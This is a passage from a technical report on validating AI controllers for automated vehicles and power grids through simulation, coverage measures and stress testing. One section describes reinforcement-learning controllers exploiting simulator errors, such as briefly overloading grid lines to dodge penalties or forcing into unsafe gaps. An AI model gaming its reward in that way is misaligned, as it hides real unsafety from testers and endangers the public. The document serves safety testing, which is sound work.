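where a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, s the gap ahead and s* the gap its driver wants. As the real gap shrinks below the desired one, the last term grows and the car brakes. Drivers who follow this formula react instantly and never look at their phones, so they will prevent crashes that the test vehicle would have caused among real people. Developers can also train simulated drivers on recordings, which gives more varied behaviour. But recordings contain few near-crashes, so the simulated drivers are least reliable in the situations that matter most for safety.

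Both kinds of traffic simulation often skip the sensors and give the planner a perfect list of objects, so they can't show when the perception software would have missed a pedestrian. A simulator with rendered sensors also produces camera images and lidar or radar readings, either with computer graphics or by reconstructing a scene from recorded drives. A reconstruction usually looks worse the further the simulated vehicle moves from the path of the vehicle that recorded it.

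Rendered images can look convincing to people and still mislead the perception software. A better check is to run the software on a recorded scene and on its rendered copy, then compare what it detects. If it detects a pedestrian at 42 metres in the recording but at 50 metres in the copy, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour gets almost 0.6 seconds more warning in simulation than on the real road.

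A learned world model replaces much of this machinery with a neural network trained on recorded driving. The network predicts the next sensor data from the recent data and the vehicle's next action, and repeating this step produces a whole drive. Developers can create unusual scenes without building each one by hand. However, the basic method does not guarantee that objects keep their size, continue to exist while hidden, or obey the laws of motion. Predictions of what follows a very hard swerve are also less reliable if the model was trained mostly on careful driving. Many of these models generate their output partly at random, so testers have to run each case several times.

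The test vehicle also needs accurate physics. Li and colleagues warn that simulated vehicles sometimes accelerate too slowly or too quickly, or have limited speed ranges, which can lead to wrong conclusions about how the driving software handles critical situations.

### Checking a simulator with matched runs

A simulator is credible if there is evidence that it predicts the real system well enough to support the claims based on it. The most direct way to get this evidence is to run the same cases in reality and in simulation, then compare the results.

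The comparison between the simulator and reality has to use the quantity in the claim. For the pedestrian claim, this is the smallest gap between the vehicle and the pedestrian, which a simulator can get wrong by a metre even when it matches the vehicle's average speed almost perfectly. For the grid claim, the quantity includes the loading of every line at every reading.

The tester then chooses cases from across the operating domain, including its edges. Vehicle testers can stage them on a closed track, where they control the surrounding traffic and can use a dummy pedestrian. Grid testers can rarely cause faults on purpose, so they depend on planned switching, tests of new equipment and recordings of real disturbances. Both groups need to record the starting conditions, because a difference in tyre wear or network layout could otherwise look like a simulator error. They also have to set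 aside some cases that aren't used to adjust the simulator. If engineers adjust it until it reproduces 20 recordings, its agreement with those 20 is little evidence of how accurately it will reproduce others.

The simulator is best compared with reality in two stages. First, the tester replays recorded actions in the simulator to check the physics without the controller. Then the controller runs in both settings and chooses its own actions. In this second stage, the results can diverge even when the simulated physics is nearly right. For example, if the controller acts when a line reaches 95% loading, and the line is at 94.9% in reality but 95.1% in simulation, it acts only in the simulation, and the two runs differ from then on. Repeating some of the real runs shows how much of the difference is ordinary variation.

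For each case, the error is the simulated value minus the measured one. The tester should report the largest error in the unsafe direction as well as the average, because errors of +2 and −2 metres average to zero. If the cases are a random sample of the operating domain, 59 are enough to say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of similar cases have an error no larger than the largest one found. This is because the chance that 59 random cases all miss the worst 5% is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

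A pass in simulation counts only if the controller passes by more than the simulator's measured error, and only for the conditions in which the tester measured that error. UN rules for automated vehicles require manufacturers to document such limits.

In the following invented example, an error in the simulator can turn a failure into a pass. The car must stay at least 1 metre from a pedestrian. The simulator assumes that the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, but on the test track the car manages only 7.2. Everything else matches. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so the error in stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

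| Speed | Smallest gap in simulation | Smallest gap on the track | Error | Result in simulation | Result on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.1 m | 1.6 m | 0.5 m | Pass | Pass |
| 40 km/h | 1.8 m | 0.9 m | 0.9 m | Pass | Fail |
| 50 km/h | 1.4 m | 0.1 m | 1.3 m | Pass | Fail |

At 50 kilometres an hour, the simulated car exceeds the required 1-metre gap by 0.4 metres, but the simulator overestimates the gap by 1.3 metres. A pass therefore doesn't show that the real car would keep the required gap, and repeating the run wouldn't help because every run contains the same error. For the real gap to be at least 1 metre, the simulated gap would have to be at least 2.3 metres. A simulated failure is more informative, because a car that comes too close in simulation would come even closer on the track.

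Engineers could correct the braking figure to 7.2, but they would then need new track runs to check the corrected simulator. None of these runs would support a claim about wet roads, where the error might be larger and have a different cause.

### When grid models missed real disturbances

Large grid models already in use have failed this kind of check. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, has investigated several cases. NERC (2021) reports that a fault near Odessa, Texas, in May 2021 led to the loss of more than 1,100 MW of solar output, even though protection equipment cleared the fault normally. The affected plants were up to 200 miles away. NERC had already analysed similar events in California.

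An ordinary N-1 study would remove the faulted equipment and calculate the new power flows. If its model kept every solar plant running, it would miss the larger loss, which happened when the plants' own electronics reduced their output. Reproducing that response requires a dynamic rather than a steady-state study, with a model of each plant that includes the relevant controls and protection. Some of these controls and protection functions respond to details of the waveform that only electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation calculates.

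Data centres cause a similar problem on the demand side. When voltage dips, a data centre may switch to its own batteries or generators to protect its computers, and so stop drawing power from the grid. NERC's *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations* (2025) describes multiple events, mostly in 2024 and 2025, in which large users unexpectedly cut their demand by 1,000 MW or more. Losing demand makes frequency rise. On a 60 Hz, 50,000 MW grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, a sudden loss of 1,000 MW of demand would raise the frequency by 0.15 Hz per second before any control responded.

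NERC's *Level 3 Alert* (2026), a paper for its board, states that planning studies did not predict the losses it had analysed since 2022 in the eastern and Texas grids. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that modelling tools could not predict how about 77% of the operating data-centre load NERC evaluated (25,504 of 33,282 MW) would behave during a disturbance. This figure doesn't give the size of the errors. MRO's *Large loads continue to reshape power grid planning and operations* (2026), from a regional reliability organisation, lists limited recording of how these loads behave during disturbances among NERC's findings, so in many places nobody could calculate the errors.

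NERC's May 2026 recommendations include the main parts of a matched-run check. In *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC asks planners to collect the settings that determine when a facility disconnects and reconnects. In its example, a relay trips the load when voltage is at 85% of nominal for 30 seconds. NERC says grid companies should then check the model against the facility as built. Where possible, they should test the facility with its computers installed and working, at full load and at no load, and with the voltage 10% above and below normal. Recorders should capture how the facility responds to later disturbances.

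NERC also wants planners to review their studies when a facility grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. These changes may make a previously accurate simulator inaccurate. The actions NERC recommends are voluntary, but the companies that received the alert had to report their progress by 3 August.

These are failures of grid models, not of AI, but they affect any AI controller tested on such a model, because the simulated data centres keep drawing power when real ones would disconnect. The 85% relay would also operate between two of Grid2Op's five-minute steps.

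### How training exploits simulator errors

A simulator error does more harm when the controller was also trained in that simulator. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns reward, including actions that succeed only because the simulator is wrong. For example, if simulated drivers always brake in time, a vehicle policy can learn to force its way into gaps that are too small, and tests in the same simulator will show smooth, successful merges.

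RL2Grid has features that a policy could exploit in this way. Because Grid2Op disconnects a line only after more than two overloaded steps, a policy can overload a line for two steps at a time and lose only some reward. Marchesini and colleagues note that real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating. Switching also carries almost no penalty in the simulator, while engineers still debate how often real equipment can switch without wearing out. Omitting this wear could matter because the policies that did well tended to rearrange the grid actively.

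A controller can exploit a simulator's errors even if they are random. Suppose a controller has 50 possible actions, all of which would really leave a line at 102% of its limit. The simulator's estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the controller picks the action with the lowest simulated loading, the simulator's estimate for that action will be about 6.7 points too low on average. The simulated loading will be about 95%, so the controller will appear to have succeeded. This error grows with the number of actions the controller can compare.

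Developers can make it harder for a controller to exploit simulator errors by varying the simulator during training, such as by changing tyre grip or sensor delay from run to run. A trick that works at only one setting then earns less reward. This protects only against errors in the properties they vary.

A second simulator can help the tester catch the remaining errors. If the second simulator's errors are the same size as the first's but independent of them, its estimate for the chosen action will centre on the true 102%, and it will show an overload about three times in four. When the two simulators disagree, the tester doesn't yet know which is right, but has found a case worth including in the matched runs.

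The second simulator has to be independent in its data and assumptions as well as its code. Two programs that use the same wrong line limits will both show the same bad action as safe. Two power-flow programs from rival companies would both show a data centre staying connected through a voltage dip if neither modelled the relays that disconnect it.

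## Choosing scenarios and measuring coverage

Once testers know how far to trust a simulator, they have to choose which scenarios to run in it. Even a narrow operating domain allows far more scenarios than anyone can run, so every test set is a sample. A pass means little unless testers can say what the sample left out. To show how much was tested, they usually report coverage, the share of a defined set of conditions that the tests have exercised.

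### From a sentence to a runnable case

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of scenario that originated in PEGASUS, a research project on automated driving. The examples here are invented.

| Level | On the road | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: plain words | A car cuts in ahead of the test vehicle | A line trips during maintenance on its neighbour |
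| Abstract: formal conditions | The car starts in the next lane and ends ahead in the same lane | One line of a pair is out at the start, and the other trips later |
| Logical: parameter ranges | The gap is 5 to 45 metres and the lane change takes 2 to 6 seconds | Demand is 40% to 95% of peak, and the trip comes within an hour |
| Concrete: one runnable case | The gap is 15 metres and the lane change takes 3 seconds | Demand is 70% of peak, and line 47 trips after 20 minutes |

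A simulator can only run concrete cases, while people usually make claims at the functional level, such as "it handles cut-ins". Somebody has to choose the ranges and values that turn such a claim into concrete cases, and a controller can pass because they chose easy ones.

Bartocci and colleagues automate the step from a scenario description to drivable paths. In their overtaking example, a car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another, passes it on the left and finishes 5 to 10 metres ahead in the original lane. A logic solver finds a sequence of manoeuvres that fits this description, and a motion planner turns the sequence into paths the car can drive. A monitor then checks the finished run against the description. Testers need this check whatever tool they use. If the simulated car brakes early and never overtakes, the run hasn't tested overtaking, and a pass shouldn't count towards it.

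### Where scenarios come from

Operating records are the best guide to how often different conditions occur. A year of control-room or fleet-driving data contains demand, weather and traffic in their real proportions. But it contains few emergencies, and it is shaped by the decisions of whoever was in charge at the time. If operators always cut wind output before a certain line overloads, the records will never include that overload. Crash and outage records contain many harmful events, but they can't include failures that haven't happened yet.

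Experts can use hazard analysis to add events that nobody has recorded. Standards add a minimum set of events that all testers share. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires each transmission operator to keep a contingency list and to classify every contingency as ordinary, exceptional or out-of-range, taking its probability into account. The list must include ordinary contingencies, such as the loss of one line, and exceptional ones, in which several components fail from a common cause. Generators (programs that produce scenarios from rules or learned patterns) can supply thousands of variants, but some will be impossible or extremely unlikely.

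Testers should label every scenario with its source. Only recorded scenarios, or others weighted to match them, support conclusions about how the controller performs on ordinary days. Testers should also set some scenarios aside, as with the matched runs for a simulator, so that developers can't tune the controller to them.

### Counting the possibilities

A common test grid with 118 substations has 186 lines. There are 186 ways to lose one line, 186 × 185 ÷ 2 = 17,205 ways to lose two, and 186 × 185 × 184 ÷ 6 = 1,055,240 ways to lose three.

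Those figures count each combination of losses once, regardless of order. But a controller acts between one loss and the next, so losing line A and then line B can end differently from losing B and then A. Counting each order separately gives 34,410 pairs and 6,331,440 triples. Testing just the unordered triples at ten levels of demand, five levels of wind and solar output, and 24 starting hours would require about 1.27 billion runs, or 40 years of computing at one second per run.

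Because the space is so large, a coverage figure depends heavily on which scenarios the tester counts in the total. Running each single loss once covers 100% of single losses, but only 1.1% of single and double losses combined, and less than 0.02% once triple losses are included.

The number of test cases for a cut-in multiplies in the same way, through its parameters rather than a long list of components. Suppose the tester varies six parameters: the speed of the test vehicle, the speed of the other car, the gap, the duration of the lane change, how hard the other car then brakes, and the grip of the tyres. Five values for each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and ten values give a million. Adding another car with four parameters, at ten values each, raises the million to 10 billion.

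### Covering pairs instead of everything

Combinatorial sampling, also called t-way sampling, reduces the number of runs by not testing every combination of values for all the parameters. The tester picks a number t, and a program builds a set of runs in which every combination of values for any t parameters appears at least once.

With t = 2, the runs for the cut-in must cover every combination of values for each pair of parameters. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and with five values per parameter, each pair has 25 combinations, for a total of 375. One run covers 15 of them, so the set needs at least 25 runs, and a known arrangement uses exactly 25. Covering every three-way combination takes 125 runs and every four-way combination takes 625, compared with 15,625 for all combinations of the six parameters.

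The 25 runs are guaranteed to include every pair of chosen values, but not every combination of three. If a certain gap and a certain braking rate always cause a crash, whatever the other four values are, one of the runs will contain that crash. If the crash also requires one particular level of tyre grip, the set will probably miss it, because the runs contain only a fifth of the combinations for any three parameters. The guarantee also doesn't cover values between the chosen ones. For example, a set with gaps of 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 metres never tests a gap of 20 metres. The tester also has to remove runs in which no driver could avoid a crash, and each removal may leave other pairs uncovered until the program adds a replacement.

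On the grid, this method suits the background conditions better than the outages. If each of the 186 lines can be either in or out of service, 11 runs are enough to cover all four combinations for every pair of lines. But most of those runs would take out dozens of lines at once, and the grid would collapse whatever the controller did. It is more useful to test each single-line outage under 25 sets of background conditions that together cover all pairs of values for demand, wind, sunshine, hour and planned maintenance. That takes 186 × 25 = 4,650 runs.

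All of these ways to reduce testing assume that one run can represent others like it. Li and colleagues argue that driving software often violates this assumption, and they define two properties the software would need for it to hold. An autopilot is *rational* if passing a hard test means it also passes easier ones, and *determinate* if completing a manoeuvre from one state means it would also complete it from any state along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested lacked these properties.

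A car might brake correctly when another vehicle cuts in 15 metres ahead, but at 20 metres, which should be easier, it might change lanes and hit a third vehicle. Testers can look for such failures by repeating runs that the controller passed, either making them slightly easier or starting them from the middle. If new failures appear, testers can't assume that the untested values between two passes are safe.

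### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Low coverage shows that some conditions went untested. If no test included fog, for example, the pass rate is no evidence of how the controller handles it. High coverage is useful only if test sets with higher coverage find more failures. To check this, the tester can plant known faults in copies of the controller, draw many test sets with the same number of runs, and see whether the sets with higher coverage expose more of the faults. The sets should be the same size because larger ones tend both to have higher coverage and to find more failures.

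Parameter coverage counts the values or combinations that the tests have tried. In ordinary software, many faults appear with a particular setting or combination of two settings, which is a good reason to cover pairs. A learned policy doesn't have separate code for each setting, so this reasoning may not apply to it. The measure also leaves out parameters that nobody listed. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCOUT* that measures of this kind often depend on one simulator's abstractions or on an explicit model of the surroundings, which makes them hard to transfer to another system.

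Situation coverage counts kinds of circumstance, such as a car turning across the test vehicle's path or two heavily loaded lines with a third out for maintenance. Yildiz and colleagues at Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro use a list of 95 types of conflict from a large study of human driving in the United States. They cut recordings into scenes of about ten seconds, and people label which conflicts each scene contains. They train a vision-language model on those labels and use it to produce many more, then train a small model on these so that labelling takes little compute. Developers can use the labels to see which conflicts are rare or missing in their data.

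The small model labels scenes from features that the vehicle's perception software has already computed. This saves computing time, but if that software misses a cyclist, the conflict with the cyclist may also be missing from the coverage count. The list is also limited, because it covers conflicts between human drivers, and driverless cars may run into other kinds of problems. The main results for SCOUT concern how accurate its labels are and how much computing it needs, and they don't show that filling gaps in coverage would expose more failures.

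A third measure counts what the other road users do. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) compared six kinds of simulated pedestrian on a straight 99-metre road. Some moved at random, some stepped out when the car came close, and others planned ahead or learned by trial and error. Each kind was tested in groups of one to five, with five batches of 100 tests per group size. In small groups, the cleverer pedestrians covered fewer situations but produced more "interesting" tests, in which someone entered the car's path while the car could still avoid them.

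The two results are connected because each test stopped as soon as it became interesting, which gave the cleverer pedestrians less time to create new situations. Someone choosing pedestrians by situation coverage would have picked those that challenged the car least. However, Franco-Vivo didn't count whether the car passed, so the experiment can't show which pedestrians exposed more failures.

Testers can also measure coverage inside the controller. Neuron coverage is the share of a neural network's units that the tests have activated above some threshold at least once. It is modelled on checking that tests have run every line of a program, but a single unit usually lacks the definite function that a line of code has. Suppose the controller fails only when two particular units are active together. Two tests that each activate one of the units would cover both but miss the failure. Meaningless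 images can also raise neuron coverage. Test sets with high neuron coverage have not been shown to find more failures, so high coverage is a weak reason to stop testing.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

When scenarios come from recorded operation, the tester can estimate how much is still missing. The method, known as the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once:

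share of future scenes that will be of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ total scenes seen

The fraction of scenes in the collection whose type appears only once is a good guide to how often the next scene will be new. This is because a scene that was removed from the collection and then encountered again would look new only if no other scene had the same type.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 scenes, and 40 types of scene have appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next scene is of a new type is 0.4%, or one in 250. A vehicle that meets 50 scenes a day should therefore meet a new type about every five days. If the fleet doubles its recordings and still has 40 types that have appeared only once, the estimate halves to 0.2%.

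The estimate assumes that scenes are independent, but recorded scenes seldom are. If a single snowy day supplies 500 scenes, most kinds of snow scene in the data appear several times, so the formula gives too low a chance of encountering new ones. Counting days instead of scenes reduces this problem. If 30 types have each appeared on only one of 200 days, the next day should bring about 30 ÷ 200 = 0.15 new types, or roughly one a week.

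The estimate also assumes that the future resembles the past, so it is no longer valid when a fleet moves to a new city or a large data centre connects to the grid. For scenarios from a generator, it measures only how much of what the generator can produce is missing.

Types of scene can be missing even when the estimate is zero. A type that occurs once in 20,000 scenes has a 61% chance of being absent from a collection of 10,000. The estimate also depends on the labels, since a tester who defines types broadly enough will soon have seen all of them. Because the formula counts scenes rather than harm, the missing 0.4% could contain most of the danger.

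### What simulated mileage is worth

Developers often report how far their software has driven in simulation, but Li and colleagues argue that general driving does not effectively cover rare and complex incidents. They also argue that testing yields knowledge only if the tester states what the tests cover, how to judge them and whether others can reproduce the results.

The total distance simulated has no technical value by itself as evidence of safety. Suppose a developer simulates 10 million kilometres of motorway driving, with another vehicle cutting in every 100 kilometres. If the gap is always more than 40 metres, all 100,000 cut-ins cover only the easiest part of the range. Another 10 million kilometres of the same traffic would double the total but add almost no new evidence. Unlike a real road, a simulator also lets the developer choose how difficult the driving is.

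The criticism is stronger when autopilots lack rationality and determinacy, because testers then learn little about the cases in between, even from a carefully spread set of scenarios. Li and colleagues conclude that testers cannot currently obtain strong enough guarantees for essential properties of autopilots. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) gives a target for safety-critical tasks of about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours, which he considers out of reach for AI components.

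Scenario testing can produce useful evidence without guaranteeing anything. A crash that testers find and confirm reveals a real defect, even if they don't know how many of the possible scenarios they have covered. Developers can also combine mileage with a coverage criterion, as Yildiz and colleagues do with their list of conflicts.

If a tester draws runs at random from a stated distribution of traffic, the share of failures estimates the failure rate for that distribution, even if the controller behaves inconsistently from run to run. The calculation does not assume that similar cases have the same result. The critics are right about totals reported alone, but simulated miles have value when the developer publishes how the simulator chose the traffic and shows that it resembles the operating domain. Even then, simple random sampling usually falls far short of confirming a target of one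 failure in 100 million hours. It is also unclear how far the results from eight open autopilots apply to the software in commercial robotaxis.

### The Iberian blackout and the contingency list

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, reports that an expert panel attributed it to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators disconnecting. Testers can compare this well-documented cascade with a standard contingency list, even though it was not an AI failure.

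ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the final sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation trips in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation trips across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula drops out of step with the rest of continental Europe |
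| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

The first three events removed 2,010 MW in 20 seconds. The generators had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down. When some of them tripped, voltage rose and caused others to trip. Many renewable plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they didn't respond to the rising voltage. Operators had to switch shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest. Automatic systems then disconnected customers, but this could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

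An N-1 test would stop at the loss of the first 355 MW. Adding more combinations to the list would be a poor way to find what happened next, because there are about 1.5 quadrillion possible sets of seven plants that could trip out of 500. The later trips shared a cause, so a tester could reach them much more directly by varying it. The tester would start with the voltage close to its upper limit, give every plant its actual protection settings, and let the simulator work out which plants trip. The settings have to come from the plants themselves, because the panel found many that differed from the requirements.

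A pass criterion can also miss a dangerous event. A section of the final report, reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), explains that voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. Europe's incident scale records a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so it did not record this one, although the overvoltage helped to trip the generators. The oscillations before the blackout did not violate any of the scale's criteria either. A tester who used that scale as the requirement would have recorded no overvoltage failure in Spain before the blackout.

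The operators' earlier actions are especially relevant to congestion controllers. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes how they responded to the oscillations by connecting more lines and reducing power exchanges, among other steps. ENTSO-E found that this damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines push voltage up. The voltage was still within its permitted range. A controller rewarded only for low line loading could raise voltage in the same way and get a better score for it. Its test set therefore needs days with light flows and high voltage, which a tester looking only for overloads would leave out.

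### When other operators use AI too

A controller can pass every test when run alone and still cause problems when it operates alongside other controllers. Suppose a line with a limit of 200 MW carries 180 MW between two regions, each with its own congestion controller. Both controllers detect 20 MW of spare capacity, and each redirects 15 MW onto the line in the same five-minute step. The line now carries 210 MW. In a test with one controller, the line would have carried 195 MW and the controller would have passed.

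RAND attempted to study such effects in its simulations, in which grid performance slipped as more operators used AI. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) models the grid as a game between companies that generate power and companies that buy it for groups of customers. In each of 1,000 rounds, one randomly selected operator chooses a new level of generation or demand. Operators usually choose the level with the highest payoff but occasionally choose a worse one. Operators with AI can pick any level, while those without it can pick only levels close to their current one.

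The researchers ran 50 simulations for each setting. With one or three AI-enabled operators of each type, the total benefit to all operators rose and remained fairly stable. With about six or more of each type, it rose faster, but more runs then fell into a much worse state and tended to stay there. Operators with AI could make large mistakes that the next operator could not offset, while those without AI made only small ones.

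This is weaker evidence about real grids than RAND's popular summary suggests by referring to "a working power grid". The model can't represent an overloaded line or a cascading failure, the working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. The summary also says that operators without AI struggled to respond, whereas Tapia and colleagues describe them mainly as a buffer that kept the system stable.

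The result also depends on what "AI" means in the model. Giving AI-enabled operators faster decisions, more reliable communications or a stronger preference for the best option did not cause the decline. In the version closest to the original model, where every operator could choose any level, runs that left the best state also usually ended in the bad one. Large moves combined with occasional errors seem to cause the decline, and people with the same freedom to choose could produce the same result.

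Even so, testers can copy the design by treating the number of AI controllers as another scenario parameter. They can repeat the same days with one, three, six and twelve controllers, mixing copies of the one being tested with controllers from other developers. Vehicle testers can vary the number of driverless cars on a narrow street, where each may wait for the others to go first. If a controller passes alone but fails alongside five copies of itself, its approval needs to limit how many can operate in one area, or how much each can change at a time.

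## Searching for failures by stress testing

A stress test is a directed search for conditions under which the controller fails. Most methods use the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next, whereas scenarios chosen for coverage can all be listed before the controller runs. The searches described here change the physical situation, such as when a power line trips, demand surges, a storm crosses the grid, or another road user brakes, cuts in or steps into the road. The controller's measurements stay accurate, because altered measurements need separate tests.

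### Minimising the margin

The search is an optimisation problem. The tester takes the set D of disturbances that the claim allows, and looks for

the disturbance d in D with the smallest margin(d)

where margin(d) is the signed margin of the run in which d occurs, which is negative if the controller fails.

The search can use the margins from earlier runs to choose the next test. Suppose cars that cut in 30, 25 and 20 metres ahead leave margins of 2.0, 1.4 and 0.7 metres. All three runs pass, but the margin shrinks as the gap does, so a shorter gap is worth trying. If the tester recorded only passes and failures, the three runs would look the same.

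### Random search and fuzzing

Random search draws each disturbance independently and ignores earlier results. If each draw has probability p of causing a failure, the chance that n runs include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of finding a failure. When p is one in a million, the same chance takes 3 million runs, or 35 days at one second each. Random search is still worth running first because it takes little effort to set up, can run on many computers at once, and doesn't depend on a guess about where the failures are.

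Fuzzing began as a way to crash ordinary software by feeding it strange inputs. For a controller, a typical fuzzer works like this:

1. It starts with a collection of scenarios, called seeds.
2. It picks a seed and changes it slightly, for example by moving another car a metre closer.
3. It runs the controller in the changed scenario and records any failure.
4. If the run came closer to failure, or the controller did something new, it adds the changed scenario to the collection.
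5. It repeats this until the time runs out.

The search might move from a cut-in at 20 metres with a margin of 0.7 metres to one at 18 metres with a margin of 0.5, and then to one at 18 metres with harder braking and a margin of −0.2. Small changes like these can reach a failure that random draws would seldom hit, but they also tend to keep the search near the first weakness it finds.

### Bayesian optimisation

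When each run is expensive, it pays to spend more computing time on choosing the next one. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far. For every untested scenario, the model predicts a margin and gives an uncertainty, which is larger in regions with few tests. One common rule is to run the scenario with the lowest value of

predicted margin − 2 × uncertainty

Suppose the model predicts a margin of 0.5 metres for a cut-in at 18 metres, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and a margin of 1.2 metres for a cut-in at 35 metres, with an uncertainty of 0.8. Subtracting twice the uncertainty from each margin gives 0.3 and −0.4, so the next run uses the 35-metre gap, although it looks easier. This helps with driving software that can fail an easy case after passing a hard one. The basic method works best when a few numbers can describe the disturbance. A storm that can trip any of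 186 lines at any moment takes too many numbers to describe.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, adapt the idea to larger problems. They train a neural network to predict failures using a stand-in for the controller, then correct the network with results from the real controller. They draw most tests from scenarios that the network rates as likely failures, and the remaining share, ε, from ordinary operation in case the network is wrong.

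Yang and colleagues state that this mixture guarantees full coverage of the failures, but that is true only with unlimited testing. If the network wrongly rates a one-in-a-million scenario as safe and ε is 10%, the scenario will come up about once in 10 million tests.

### Adaptive stress testing

The disturbance with the smallest margin may be very unlikely, so adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure. The tester uses RL to train a second policy, which controls the surroundings. At each step, this policy chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's next move. The simulator then simulates the controller's response and returns the disturbance's probability and whether the controller has failed.

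*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) gives the reward in this form:

- log p(a) for each disturbance a, where p(a) is its probability
- 0 if the run ends in a failure
- −α − β × distance if the run ends without one, where the distance measures how far the run was from failing

Probabilities are below 1, so their logarithms are negative, and less likely disturbances lower the score more. α and β are large enough that even a very unlikely failure scores better than no failure.

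In an invented example, a pedestrian crossing a road makes three choices. At each step the pedestrian walks steadily with probability 0.9, hurries with probability 0.09 or stops with probability 0.01. The penalties, α = 100,000 and β = 10,000 per metre, come from a similar crossing in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020).

| Pedestrian's choices | Outcome | Probability of the path | Sum of log p(a) | Reward at the end | Total |
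|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, steady, steady | Car passes 1.5 m away | 0.729 | −0.32 | −115,000 | −115,000.32 |
| Stop, hurry, hurry | Collision | 0.000081 | −9.42 | 0 | −9.42 |
| Steady, steady, stop | Collision | 0.0081 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |

The pedestrian who walks steadily and then stops gives the best total. The car collides with this pedestrian because it had planned to pass behind them after they left the lane. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total for a collision is the logarithm of the path's probability. This collision is 100 times as likely as the one in which the pedestrian stops and then hurries. The distance term helps before the search has found any collision, because a miss by half a metre scores 10,000 more than a miss by 1.5 metres.

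The method doesn't need access to the controller's code. Koren and colleagues describe its use on ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision avoidance systems, where a failure means two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In that case, the search chose only the seeds for the simulator's random numbers. (In their pedestrian example, it also controlled the noise in the car's sensors, which a purely physical test would leave out.) *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) extends the method to compare two systems by searching for failures that occur in one but not the other. A tester could use this to find what a software update has made worse, or where a learned controller does worse than its baseline.

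The result is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. The reward above treats disturbances as independent, but a single storm can cause several. Suppose each of two lines has a 1 in 1,000 chance of tripping in a given hour. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one in a million chance of losing both. If a storm that brings down both lines arrives once in 10,000 hours, the real chance is at least 100 times higher, and the search will rank the double loss far too low. The tester should model the storm itself as a disturbance that causes the line losses.

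Koren and colleagues argue that the most likely failure gives a bound, since every other failure is at most as likely. The bound applies to each path separately, not to the total probability of failure. A thousand paths with a probability of 0.0001 each add up to 0.1, more than ten times the 0.0081 of the best path in the example. The bound also holds only if the search found the most likely path, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search can settle on one that is only better than its neighbours.

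Rewarding likely disturbances can even teach the search to choose only ordinary behaviour and never cause a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. They removed the distance term and tried Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising situations and explores from there. It found collisions at a pedestrian crossing in scenarios where other RL methods could not, so someone who had run only those methods might have concluded that the car was safe.

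### The opponent in the grid competition

Grid researchers have mostly tested controllers against a simpler adversary. RTE's competition series, Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), added an opponent in the 2020 "robustness track", which used about a third of the 118-substation test grid in Grid2Op. Once a day, at a random moment, the opponent disconnects one of ten lines for four hours, and it is more likely to choose a line carrying more than its usual load (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020, *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*).

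This opponent searches at random, with more weight on heavily loaded lines, and doesn't learn from the controller's mistakes. A controller that survives has therefore been tested on a sample of bad days rather than the worst ones. Omnes and colleagues considered training an opponent but decided they would first need reliable and varied controllers to train it against.

Several controllers were tested on both the robustness track and an earlier competition that had no opponent. A controller scores 0 if it performs the same as taking no action, 80 if it completes a scenario, and up to 20 more points for keeping operating costs low.

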